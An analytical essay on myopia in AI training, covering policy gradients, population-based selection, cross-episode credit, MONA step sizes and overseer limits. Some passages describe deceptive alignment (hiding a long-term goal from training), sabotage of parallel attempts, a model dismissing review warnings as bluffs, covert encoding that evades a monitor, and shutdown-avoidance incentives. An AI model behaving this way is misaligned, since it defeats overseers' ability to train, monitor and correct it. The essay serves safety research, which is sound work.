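Carlsmith's understanding is that simple policy gradients teach the agent to take, even though a habit of giving earns more over many days. But he is confused about one point. On a day that starts with a gift, the agent gets more reward than expected whatever it does, and training reinforces whatever it did. He wonders whether this might favor giving.

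The numbers show that it doesn't. Suppose the agent currently gives half the time, so its average reward is 5.5.

| Yesterday | Today | Reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | Gives | 10 | +4.5 |
| Gave | Takes | 11 | +5.5 |
| Took | Gives | 0 | −5.5 |
| Took | Takes | 1 | −4.5 |

After a gift, training reinforces giving, but it reinforces taking more. The agent chooses today's action independently of yesterday's, so a day when it gives is as likely to follow a gift as a day when it takes. On average, giving gets −0.5 and taking gets +0.5. The update credits a gift to the action taken on the day it arrives, not to the earlier action that produced it.

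A procedure that compared whole agents would reach the opposite result, because an agent that gives 90% of the time averages 9.1 a day, while one that gives 10% of the time averages 1.9.

### Playing against one's own last move

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested both kinds of procedure on very small learners. They were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can get better at predicting clicks or can change their users until their clicks are easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users "hidden" when a learner acts as if it weren't there, and they wanted to know which training methods keep it hidden.

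In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see. A step is one move, and the rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent averages 0 per move if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Krueger and colleagues trained agents at $\gamma = 0$ with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. The agents learned to defect almost every time, as expected from the arithmetic for Carlsmith's example.

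The next experiment added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%. The ranking used only the reward on the last move before each selection. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained at $\gamma = 0$.

This happened even with selection after every move, when the ranking can't reflect a longer horizon. The reason is that an agent cooperating now was probably cooperating a move ago, so it tends to have a good starting position. Suppose five agents are cooperating and one switches to defection. It scores 0.5 once, and selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. The copy also scores 0.5 once. After that, both defectors score −0.5 while the cooperators score 0, and selection starts to replace the defectors.

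A longer horizon can also produce cooperation by itself. Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection with a second REINFORCE loop, and cooperation appeared when that loop maximized the total reward over several moves but not when it maximized the reward from a single move.

The most surprising result involved no outer loop. A Q-learning agent estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, each estimate was the average immediate reward so far, and the agent chose at random 10% of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which brings the average for cooperating close to 0. When it defects several times in a row, the average for defecting falls. In 10 of 30 runs, both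 estimates settled at about −0.07 and the agent kept cooperating most of the time. Cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 moves.

However, Krueger and colleagues gave each of these agents an invented memory of a penalty for defecting and started it from a cooperative move. Without that start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that $\gamma = 0$ doesn't guarantee myopic behavior under every algorithm, but it's weak evidence that Q-learning agents would often cooperate in practice.

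They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which puts each learner in a different copy of the environment after every move, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time. Cooperation under population-based training fell close to its level without selection, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every move.

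Swapping failed as a remedy in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Selection among 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit such changes. Swapping may not suit this environment because the user populations diverge, so the best predictions for one no longer fit another.

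Developers train language-model agents mostly with policy gradients, so the reassuring result for that method is the most relevant. They also select among training settings and saved versions of a model. Carlsmith expects this outer-loop selection to be weaker than gradient descent, which seems right in most cases. Selection can favor cooperation across episodes only if the candidates differ in how much they cooperate and the score reflects the later benefit. Picking the best of eight saved models once is much weaker selection than ranking a thousand agents after every few moves.

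### Trying the test on language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a follow-up to the 2020 paper, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma on language models. It reports no results, but it explains why the test is harder to interpret for a pretrained model. A language model already has habits from its training text and someone has to communicate the goal to it, whereas the original learners started with no habits and learned the goal from the reward.

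A prompt could do that, but the result might depend on the wording. The author prefers to fine-tune the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning, and would treat a failure as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. One commenter objected that a model might cooperate only because it is imitating an agent that plans ahead. The author suggested making the game very different from the training text, for instance by using an invented language. A capable model could also recognize the test, since the paper is probably in its training data, and defect to pass it.

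An advantage of the fine-tuning version is that, under a policy gradient with $\gamma = 0$, the updates favor defection from the start, whatever the model's initial habits. Imitation could explain cooperation in the first few rounds, but cooperation that persisted through a long run would need another explanation.

Other studies use "myopic" in a different sense, to describe a preference for smaller immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) includes a choice between one candy today and ten in a week, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses similar questions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) tested whether prompts could make models favor the present or the future. Most models fell well short of the benchmark,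 and some, including GPT-4o, tended to discount the future more steeply when told to take a long view.

These answers are stated preferences about an imaginary person's rewards. The candy isn't real, and the answers have no effect on the model's later training. A model could choose the ten candies every time and still never give up reward in one episode to gain reward in another.

### How separate episodes become linked

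Training can encourage a model to invest in a later episode only if the model's action affects that episode and the resulting reward is credited to the action. The first condition is easy to meet. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues) describes an agent that tries to raise engagement on Twitter and can retrieve its earlier tweets before writing new ones. Its outputs change the world and then become its inputs, and this feedback loop can produce harmful side effects without any change to the weights.

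Memory files are a more deliberate link between tasks. Suppose a coding agent ends every task by writing a note that it will read at the start of the next one. If training scores each task separately, the agent gets no credit for writing a note that saves time on the next task. If training instead adds up the scores for ten tasks, with the same file and notes, the agent gets credit for how a note helps on later tasks, and the incentivized episode is ten tasks long.

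*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) deliberately links episodes. The environment resets between attempts at the same task, but the agent keeps the transcript of every earlier attempt, so it can learn from a failure without updating its weights. If the reward covers the whole series, an agent could get more reward by exploring on its first attempt, even though that attempt would count as a failed episode.

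Training on user data can reward a model for what happens after an episode ends, and designers might not notice. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot every month and rewards every reply it gave to customers who renewed their subscriptions. A reply in the first week then gets credit for a renewal in the fourth. Training favors replies that keep customers dependent on the service for a month, even if the company still calls each conversation an episode.

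*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. By this definition, an episode need not match a transcript. If a model finishes a task and then reviews its own work for a separate reward, one transcript contains two episodes. An episode can also span several transcripts, as when agents work separately but share one score.

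The essay also points out that group-based scoring makes each attempt's advantage depend on the other attempts' rewards. Under GRPO, four attempts that all earn 1 have advantages of 0. If one attempt could make the other three fail, for example by corrupting a file they all use, it would still earn 1 but its advantage would rise to +1.73, so training would reinforce the sabotage. This can only happen if the attempts can affect one another, which a careful designer would prevent.

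Behavior can also spread between uses of a model without any reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) warns that an ambitious goal might arise in one deployed copy and reach others through persistent memory, shared context or online learning. The goal might need to arise only once. A note that leads later copies to preserve it will tend to survive, whether or not it helps with their tasks. This scenario is hypothetical, but resetting the environment wouldn't prevent it if the memory survived.

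### Goals that outlast the episode

Even if no update depends on anything after the episode, the model could still care about what comes later, because training selects behavior and different goals can lead to the same behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, running to the right earned the reward, and the agent learned to do that. For the same reason, a model can learn a goal that extends too far in time. If every coin a model can reach is available within ten minutes, "collect coins in the next ten minutes" and "collect as many coins as possible, ever" earn the same reward.

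To tell the two goals apart, training has to include a choice between them. Imagine that the model can have five coins now, or three now and twenty tomorrow:

| What the model wants | Only coins within the episode available | Five now, or three now and twenty tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Coins in this episode | Collects them | Takes five |
| Coins over all time | Collects them | Takes three and waits |
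| Coins over all time, and it expects training to change its goals | Collects them | Takes five |

The second model loses two coins of reward, so training updates it away from that choice. The third understands that waiting would lead to such an update, so it behaves like the first. This is another case of deceptive alignment, even though the model never received any reward from beyond an episode.

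Training might produce either of the longer goals because, as Carlsmith suggests, goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve the problem it has been given may still care about the solution after its five minutes are up. A goal without a time limit could also be simpler to represent. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that, under some simplifying conditions, an agent that learns a goal consistent with the rewards it received in training is still likely to have incentives to avoid shutdown. Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, has also questioned whether a model's goals would concern only its current run.

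The reply is that training doesn't directly push a model toward goals beyond the episode, and pushes against them whenever they reduce reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter asking the world to solve the problem sometime in the next century. The letter might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but the model would score badly, and training would make it less likely to write such a letter again. Designers can deliberately create such conflicts with choices like the one between five coins and three.

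Habits that no longer increase reward can disappear even without a special test. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on training language agents that operate in continuous time, reports that behaviors "are not preserved by default" under a reward made of several terms. But this finding concerns visible behavior. Training updates do not select against a long-term goal that never affects behavior during training.

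These tests work best before a model understands that it is in training, because until then it has no reason to hide its preference. Afterwards, a model that takes the five coins could have either goal. Carlsmith also doubts that training always removes every goal that slightly lowers reward.

In a less common story, training lengthens a goal *because* the longer version makes the model perform better. For example, a model that understands its training might want to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, and its curiosity might sometimes distract it from the task. If it cared about satisfying its curiosity for years to come, it might do the task well to protect that goal. But gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to raise the reward, and extending the goal from ten minutes to eleven probably wouldn't motivate this strategy. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle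 but doesn't rule the story out, since very high-dimensional spaces can contain paths that nobody would have guessed.

Redwood Research has a further argument against expecting long-term goals. A model that seeks reward only as a means to something later has to keep reasoning from the later goal to the reward. Because that reasoning always reaches the same conclusion in training, the mechanism for it might gradually disappear, leaving a model that pursues reward for its own sake. The argument is plausible for a model that repeats the reasoning on every task, but less so if the long-term goal is useful elsewhere or the reasoning takes little computation.

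### A short-sighted goal can still lead to far-sighted actions

A model may also value only the current episode and still do things that benefit later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways this could happen, using the button that gives +1 reward now and reduces the next episode's reward by 10. In one, an agent might reason that its predecessor was nearly identical and faced the same choice. If both press, the agent gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both refrain, it gets 0. The agent refrains because it treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's.

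An agent's uncertainty about its own position could have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, and an agent doesn't know which step it is in. If it assigns probability $q$ to being after step 1,000, its expected reward from pressing is $1 - 10q$. It should refrain when $q$ is above 10%, even if it cares only about its own step.

A policy gradient trains against the first of these habits whenever the situation occurs in training, because the predecessor has already acted and pressing always earns 1 more. A commenter on the post makes this point about a range of similar dilemmas, but expects selection among whole policies to permit more cooperation. However, ordinary training may contain few such dilemmas, so a capable model might first encounter one in deployment.

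A model might also come to care about the long term by reflecting on its goals. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model with mostly short-term goals and a few long-term ones could drift toward the long-term ones as it reflects, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to make sure it still wants that later. Carlsmith is more doubtful that reflection would have this effect. Some people have concluded from philosophy that they should care about the very distant future, but many reflective people still choose short-term aims.

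### Evidence from recent models

The clearest recent evidence is that some models reason about how someone will grade them. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model considers a warning that people may review its work, then convinces itself that the dataset is too large for a real review and that the warning is a bluff. A commenter who compared versions of the model tentatively concludes that training for capabilities creates a drive toward reward or high scores, and that safety training can undo or at least mask this drive.

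*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason for this drive. In its mathematical toy model, thinking about the reward becomes more likely to prevail as the training tasks become more varied, presumably because the same habit works on all of them. This result comes only from the toy model, so it remains a hypothesis about real models.

Observing such a model may not reveal its motives, because it can behave differently depending on what it believes about oversight. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that Højmark and colleagues therefore try to change those beliefs by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. These can teach a model, for example, that graders reward a certain behavior or that nobody monitors a certain setting. Researchers can then see whether the model's behavior changes with the belief.

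None of this requires a model to care about anything after its episode. We would expect a model that pursues reward within its episode to consider whether anyone will check its work. Evidence that a model cares about what happens later would have to show it giving up reward in one episode because it expected doing so to affect later training or deployment.

*Fitness-Seekers* describes an "honest test" that comes closer. Developers offer a model real control over its own weights and training process, inside an isolated container, and tell it the truth about the arrangement. A model that seeks only reward in this episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to stop using it afterwards, while a model that seeks to remain in use should refrain.

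The result depends on whether the model believes the offer. A weak long-term motive would also be hard to detect, because the immediate reward would outweigh it. The motive might still matter in deployment, where a model could find an opportunity to sabotage quietly while losing almost no reward.

Using such tests repeatedly also creates an outer loop. If developers discard every model that takes the reward and retrain until one doesn't, they favor models that give up immediate reward to stay in use. Population-based training had much the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

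### Days, turns and tokens

Even a model that is myopic per episode can have a long horizon if its episodes are long. Carlsmith considers episodes that last a month. A model that wants reward within the episode would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if that would bring it reward before the month ended. Training still wouldn't directly encourage it to care about the following year. But it would give the model practice in predicting and planning for distant results, and Carlsmith thinks this makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely.

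Running many episodes that each last a year is impractical. For year-long goals, developers could instead reward short-term actions that look likely to produce the right long-term result, much as MONA's approval does. If this works as intended, the model cares about results far beyond its episode. But the evaluator has to judge actions without seeing those results. It may not be able to tell whether a plan that would make a company successful would also seriously harm others, so it can reinforce the wrong long-term goal.

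The number of tokens is a poor measure of how long an episode lasts. The coding agent described earlier writes 240,000 tokens, which takes 40 minutes at 100 tokens a second. If each of its thirty commands starts a build that takes an hour, the same episode lasts more than 30 hours. An agent that negotiates by email might spend most of ten days waiting for replies and write only a few thousand tokens. A per-turn discount also ignores elapsed time, since it shrinks a reward 20 turns away by the same amount whether those turns take 20 seconds or 20 days.

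Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode in calendar time, but doubts that a model would naturally track time that way. It might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks because training always allowed it 100. Those clicks take a few seconds in a fast simulator, but could take a week on a real website with slow approvals. A goal limited by clicks can therefore extend beyond any fixed number of days, and Carlsmith takes this as a reason to expect more goals that outlast the training episode.

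In deployment, there may be no reward or reset to mark where an episode ends. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a reward-seeking model might act as though it were still in training and guess which of its actions would share a reward. If it thinks its episode ends when it finishes one small task, it has little time to gain control of anything, but if it treats its whole deployment as one episode, it could spend months preparing and still be myopic per episode.

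## Is there a non-arbitrary way to define a step?

If a model's whole deployment is one episode, and that episode counts as one step, the model could spend months preparing for something and still be called myopic. The label is then not very informative, unless there is a reason other than convenience for where a step ends. A step could end when the environment responds, where training stops passing credit back, or at the limit of what an overseer can judge. Perhaps none of these definitions is right, and researchers should drop the label and specify which consequences the agent takes into account.

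Three hypothetical cases help show how these answers differ. In the plain trace, a model reasons for 100,000 tokens without calling a tool, then gives an answer and receives one reward. In the interrupted trace, it writes the same text but calls a clock tool after every 1,000 tokens and ignores the result. The 99 calls split the trace into 100 responses. In the launched program, the model writes one 5,000-token response containing a complete program, which then trades on its own for three days.

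| Where a step ends | Plain trace | Interrupted trace | Launched program |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a reply or a reward | 1 step | 100 steps, or 1 if the clock's replies don't count | 1 step |
| Where credit stops | 1 step | 1 step if credit crosses the replies, 100 if not | Depends on when developers measure the result |
| At the limit of what an overseer can judge (here, 2,000 tokens) and of acceptable harm | 50 steps | 50 steps | Too dangerous to be one step |
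| Nowhere in particular | The final score counts toward every token | The same, if credit crosses the replies | Developers state whether three days of profit count |

### When something comes back

Farquhar and colleagues end a step at a reward or at a reply that the policy could condition on. One strength of this rule is that anyone with a log of the run can find most of the boundaries. The rule also follows the flow of information, because the model receives nothing new while it writes a response. Apart from randomness in sampling, it could have determined the whole text in advance.

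A plan that spans several replies has to cover what the agent would do after each possible reply. If a plan has five responses, with three possible replies after each of the first four, it contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 different responses, and a careful overseer would have to consider them all. A single response as long as five of these has only one version to check. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that this branching makes a series of steps harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, but they don't test it.

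The interrupted trace is a problem for the rule because the policy could condition on the time, so on a strict reading the trace has 100 steps. Training that is myopic per step would then reward only the last 1,000 tokens. Adding a clock would have shortened the training's horizon without changing the reasoning. A developer could also make each step longer by merging many tool calls into one script.

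We could ignore replies that carry no information when we divide a run into steps. That works for a tool that always returns "OK", but a clock's reply does carry information. The amount of information is also a poor guide to a reply's importance. "Tests failed" carries at most one bit but may change everything the agent does next, while a long web page may have no effect. A reply matters to the extent that it could improve the agent's later choices, which depends on the task and the agent's aims, so we can't identify step boundaries from a log alone.

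The step count also depends on how developers assign rewards. If they score each of 200 paragraphs in the plain trace, the trace counts as 200 steps under the rule instead of one, even if they sum the scores and the training stays as far-sighted as before.

The launched program is a more serious problem. If it checks prices once a minute, it makes 4,320 decisions in three days, each depending on how the market just moved. The rule would count at least 4,320 steps if the model made those decisions itself, one response at a time, but it counts only one because the model wrote them into code. The program's conditional statements still contain all the branching that was supposed to make long plans hard to evaluate. If the reward is the profit after three days, even training that is myopic per response reinforces a three-day strategy.

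Farquhar and colleagues write that most environments have a natural step size, such as a turn of dialogue or an HTTP call (a single request to a web server). The launched program is one step if a step is a turn of dialogue, and thousands if a step is an HTTP call. The rule measures how often the model gets to choose again, which can be a poor guide to how much effect each choice has.

### Where credit stops

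In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith treats the incentivized episode as the most natural unit for separating models that scheme from models that don't. The weight updates determine its length, regardless of how the text is laid out.

This rule handles the clock well because the number of units depends on how training assigns credit, not on whether a clock is present. If training carries the final reward back across the clock's replies, the interrupted trace is one unit of 100,000 tokens, like the plain one, whereas it has 100 units if training stops credit at each reply.

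For the launched program, the unit depends on what the developers measure. If they score the code in a ten-minute simulation and never use the results of the real trades, the unit ends with the simulation, even though the program runs for three days. If they wait and use the actual profit, the unit lasts three days.

A reader's comment on Carlsmith's text extends the idea from time to space. It defines an episode, roughly, as everything on a path from an action to a reward. The trading program's episode includes the exchange and the account whose balance sets the reward, but not the data center's electricity bill, unless someone subtracts the bill from the profit. This definition is useful for thinking about safety because tampering can raise an agent's reward only if it affects something on the path.

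Credit doesn't always stop at a definite point, though. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, a reward 100 turns away keeps 0.6% of its value, and whether to count it as inside the unit is an arbitrary choice. M-step myopia doesn't define separate units either, because its windows overlap.

Defining a step as the stretch over which training passes credit back also makes every agent myopic per step in its training by definition, because no reward beyond the end of a step ever counts. This includes the coding agent with its thirty turns and an agent with year-long episodes. The definition therefore can't tell us which agents deserve to be called myopic. All the useful information is in the length of the step, which is a fair reason to report that length.

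Carlsmith admits that a precise definition gets tricky when developers reward an action today because it looks profitable in the long run, much as a MONA overseer would. The model that earns the most reward may then be one that pursues long-term profit. He agrees that it is natural to describe such training as pushing the model directly toward a long-term goal, but he still counts the goal as reaching beyond the episode.

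### What an overseer can judge

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues recommend a different unit. They advise developers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately, and to shrink it further if necessary to keep it safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous.

MONA leaves single-step hacks to the overseer, so a step ought to be something the overseer can deal with.

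In an online discussion of computer-using agents, Shah considered a version of the question of whether to make steps as short as possible for safety. If an action is only about 10 tokens, enough to click a button, he would use much larger steps of perhaps 100 actions, or about 1,000 tokens each. A task of 5,000 clicks then needs 50 judgements instead of 5,000, and each judgement is about something recognizable, such as filling in a form.

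Under this rule, elapsed time doesn't matter, because the overseer can skip the replies and read the same text. The launched program isn't acceptable as one step, since three days of unsupervised trading could do a lot of damage. Reviewing the code in smaller pieces doesn't fix that, because even if an overseer approves fifty functions one at a time, a command of a few tokens still starts all three days of trading. The limit has to apply to what the program does, for example by making it stop for approval after every 100 trades or giving it access to only a small amount of money.

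In practice this rule gives the most sensible results of the three, but it makes the size of a step depend on the overseer as well as the agent. The same response may be one step for an expert overseer and far too much for a novice. Farquhar and colleagues accept this dependence. They think a long step might be fine for a weak agent, but a strongly superhuman one may need very short steps, and nobody knows how short. A unit can depend on circumstances without being arbitrary, just as a safe dose of a drug depends on the patient.

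A bigger difficulty is that longer steps aren't always harder to judge. People can run tests on a finished program but often can't usefully test half of one. AlphaGo's Move 37 was a single short action, yet it baffled top players. So there may be no length below which an overseer can judge every step. The harm limit can also rule out every usable step length, since one web request can delete a database or transfer a fortune.

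The overseer also has to know where its own judgement fails. Developers could estimate this by planting flaws in steps of different lengths and counting how many the overseer finds. If it catches 95% of them in 500-token steps and 70% in 5,000-token steps, the shorter step is safer. But this test covers only flaws that developers know how to plant, and MONA is meant to deal with hacks that nobody knows to look for.

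A longer step also changes what the overseer's approval is based on. Heath notes that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on achieved outcomes, and a longer step can increase that dependence even if the overseer never looks past the step's end. If a step of 100 clicks includes the page that opened after each click, the overseer judges the first click already knowing where the next 99 led. If the step is the whole episode, the overseer judges the finished result rather than predicting it.

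### Is per-step myopia easier to verify?

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger wanted to check the model itself as well as choose what training rewards. A second model would help oversee the first by watching for early signs of non-myopia, which training would penalize.

Hubinger thought some kinds of myopia would be much easier to verify by inspection than others. An agent that is myopic per episode can plan over many steps, so an inspector who finds planning must also work out whether it extends past the end of the episode. Hubinger saw no good way to tell. An agent that is myopic per step has no use for multi-step planning, so the inspector only has to check whether there is any.

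The argument works if no search happens within a step. A chess program that picks whichever move wins the most material immediately doesn't need to consider the opponent's replies, so an inspector who finds it searching through future moves has found a violation.

Reasoning models don't fit this picture. If the step is a response, one step can hold 100,000 tokens in which the model tries approaches, compares them and backs out of dead ends. That is optimization over hundreds of lines of reasoning, and all of it is permitted. A detector that only looks for search would go off on almost every competent response. To separate permitted search from forbidden search, the inspector has to find out whether it continues past the end of the response. This is the question about extent that Hubinger hoped to avoid. (The assumption was already a bit strained in his own proposal, where one step of the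 persuading model is a whole written argument.)

Even search that crosses the boundary may be innocent. Suppose a coding agent reasons that renaming a function now will break two files it needs next turn, so it fixes those files first. Under MONA, an agent that wants only approval for its current step has a good reason to think about the next one. Another agent might run the same search because it wants the reward in that later turn. To tell them apart, the inspector has to know why each agent is searching, which is harder than finding out how far ahead it searches.

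Finding no lookahead would not be enough either. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes agents that value only their own time step but might still agree to leave the harmful button alone if their predecessors did. Discussing a related case under his proposal, Hubinger explained that he meant myopia in a causal sense. The agent should choose the best action for its short-term objective while taking the other model as given, ignoring any effect of its own policy on how that model came to behave. He thought a myopic agent that did count such effects could still be deceptive. A detector for multi-step search might not distinguish an agent that counts these effects from one that ignores them.

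Defining a step as one token would make the test too strict. It would leave much less room for search inside a step, because the model computes each token in a single pass through the network, but it would also forbid planning across tokens. Models with only a billion parameters already plan toward a rhyme, and a reasoning trace is useless unless its early tokens prepare for later ones.

The argument still applies to components that shouldn't be searching at all. In the simplest version of Hubinger's proposal, one of the two models only predicts the probability that a person will answer yes. If that model outputs the probability without reasoning in words, signs of planning over several steps would be suspicious, and an inspector wouldn't need to know how far ahead the plans went.

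For models that do reason in words, a monitor can read the trace and look for plans that reach into later responses. This helps, but a plan may not appear in the text, and a model can coordinate two steps covertly even when training rewards it for being open. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned *more* for openly mentioning an applicant's nationality in its summary. Under ordinary training, it still left the nationality out and passed the information to its next response in disguised form. They think the model already had a habit of not mentioning nationality, which shaped what it explored.

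Another approach is to contain the search without trying to detect it. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on the idea now called MONA, treats it as essential that the AI is cut off from the outside world while it is thinking. The model can then search without limit during a step, but nothing outside changes until the step ends. This works well for the plain trace, but it gives no protection once somebody launches the trading program, and it leaves open whether the model is thinking about later steps.

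### Which acts are alternatives?

In the 1960s, Hector-Neri Castañeda raised a related problem for utilitarianism, roughly the view that people ought to do whatever has the best results. He argued that it contradicts itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates his argument with Tom, a teacher who ought to open the window and shut the door. If he ought to do both, he ought to do each. Under utilitarianism, each act must then have better results than any alternative, including the other act, which is impossible.

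Lars Bergström replied that these acts aren't alternatives, because Tom can do both. Two acts are alternatives only if doing one rules out the other. His reply shifted the debate to which acts, or series of acts, a person should compare.

In the standard example, a student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper. Suppose agreeing and reviewing the paper is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and agreeing but not reviewing it is worth 0. If she agrees, she could review it, but she won't. If "agree and review" counts as one act, it is her best option, worth 10. If agreeing is an act by itself, and we take her later behavior as given, agreeing leads to 0 and declining leads to 5.

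Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she could perform over her life. Actualists think she should decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. As in the backup example, where giving up 1 point avoids losing 3, counting a series of acts as one act changes the verdict without changing the values.

Policy-gradient training is closer to actualism, because it credits an early action with the results of whatever the current policy goes on to do. Suppose Procrastinate reviews 10% of the papers she agrees to review. Agreeing is then worth 1 on average, and training pushes her toward declining, even though the best series of actions starts with agreeing. If she reviewed more than half of them, training would push her toward agreeing. Each time she agrees and follows through, training also makes her more likely to review in the future,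 so the result can depend on whether she first learns to decline or to review. This is one way to see why SeeUPO updates the last turn before the earlier ones.

Bergström's point applies to training as well. It makes sense to compare the score of searching first with the score of guessing first, because an agent can't do both first. This reasoning doesn't apply to a search and the draft that follows it, because the agent can do both.

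The comparison supports the claim that a verdict can depend on how one divides up behavior, even when everyone agrees on the value of every outcome. It supports little about myopia, because actualists and possibilists both count consequences however distant they are, and disagree only about whether to take a person's future failings as given. Also, a philosopher who redescribes two acts as one doesn't change how Procrastinate behaves, but a developer who moves the point where credit stops will train a different agent.

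The philosophers also want to know what Procrastinate is obligated to do, and some have proposed principled answers. Douglas Portmore argues that something is an option for a person only if she has the right kind of control over it. As a definition of a step, this doesn't obviously favor the token, the response or the episode. A language model samples each token anew, so starting a response doesn't settle how it will end, just as agreeing to the review doesn't settle whether Procrastinate will write it. Launching a program is the clearest example of settling a long series of actions at once, but safety researchers would be especially reluctant to treat everything the program does as a single step.

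### Naming the consequences

The strongest reason to give up on a single correct definition of a step is that the three rules identify different things. Replies mark when the model can next respond to something new, credit determines what training reinforces, and an overseer's abilities determine what people can supervise. A developer may need to know all three, and they can put the boundaries between steps in different places.

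Researchers have also used "myopic training" to mean different things. It can mean training with γ = 0, training with γ = 0 that also gives an agent no reason to cooperate with its past self, or training in which no human looks at the model's output. Some of the Q-learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma were trained with γ = 0 and still learned to cooperate. In pretraining on fixed text, no human looks at the model's output, but training still adjusts computations at earlier tokens to help predict later ones.

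The alternative is to state the weights directly. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that reward $j$ has in the score of token $i$. The score is then

$$G_i = \sum_j w_{ij} R_j$$

Myopia per response sets $w_{ij}$ to 1 for rewards between the token and the end of its response, and to 0 for all others. A table of weights can also express the sliding window of M-step myopia, which no set of discounts on transitions can express. If a different tokenizer splits one token into two, both get the original token's row, and nothing else has to change.

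For the plain trace, the developers would state that the final score counts in full toward all 100,000 tokens and that no later reward counts. The same statement covers the interrupted trace if the score also counts toward tokens written before the clock's replies. For the launched program, they would state either that three days of profit count toward the response or that only the result of a ten-minute simulation does. Both versions are myopic per response, but only the first rewards the model for finding a way to manipulate the market on the third day.

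The weights don't show what each reward measures or predicts, so the statement has to cover that too. In MONA's table, for example, each action gets credit for one step's reward, but the table doesn't show that the reward contains a forecast. The statement might specify that the reward includes an overseer's forecast of next year's sales but not the actual sales. If developers choose among saved versions of a model by how many users renew their subscriptions, the statement has to list that separately, because the choice favors some behavior without giving any token credit.

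One objection is that designers need a target, and a table of weights only describes what they have built. In the debate over Ngo's criticisms of myopic training, one participant suggested reserving the term for training in which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in outcomes. This captures much of what people wanted from myopia without mentioning a unit, but it is hard to decide which errors are small. Wrongly approving one short command looks like a small error, but if the command launches the trading program, the outcome could be very bad. The definition therefore needs a limit on how much a single approved action can do, and choosing that limit brings back the problem of step size.

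For the coding agent, a full statement might be that the test result after the thirtieth turn counts in full toward every token the agent wrote, that nothing after the reset counts, that no reward includes a forecast, and that the developers kept whichever of eight saved versions passed the most tests. "Myopic per episode" conveys only that nothing after the reset counts.
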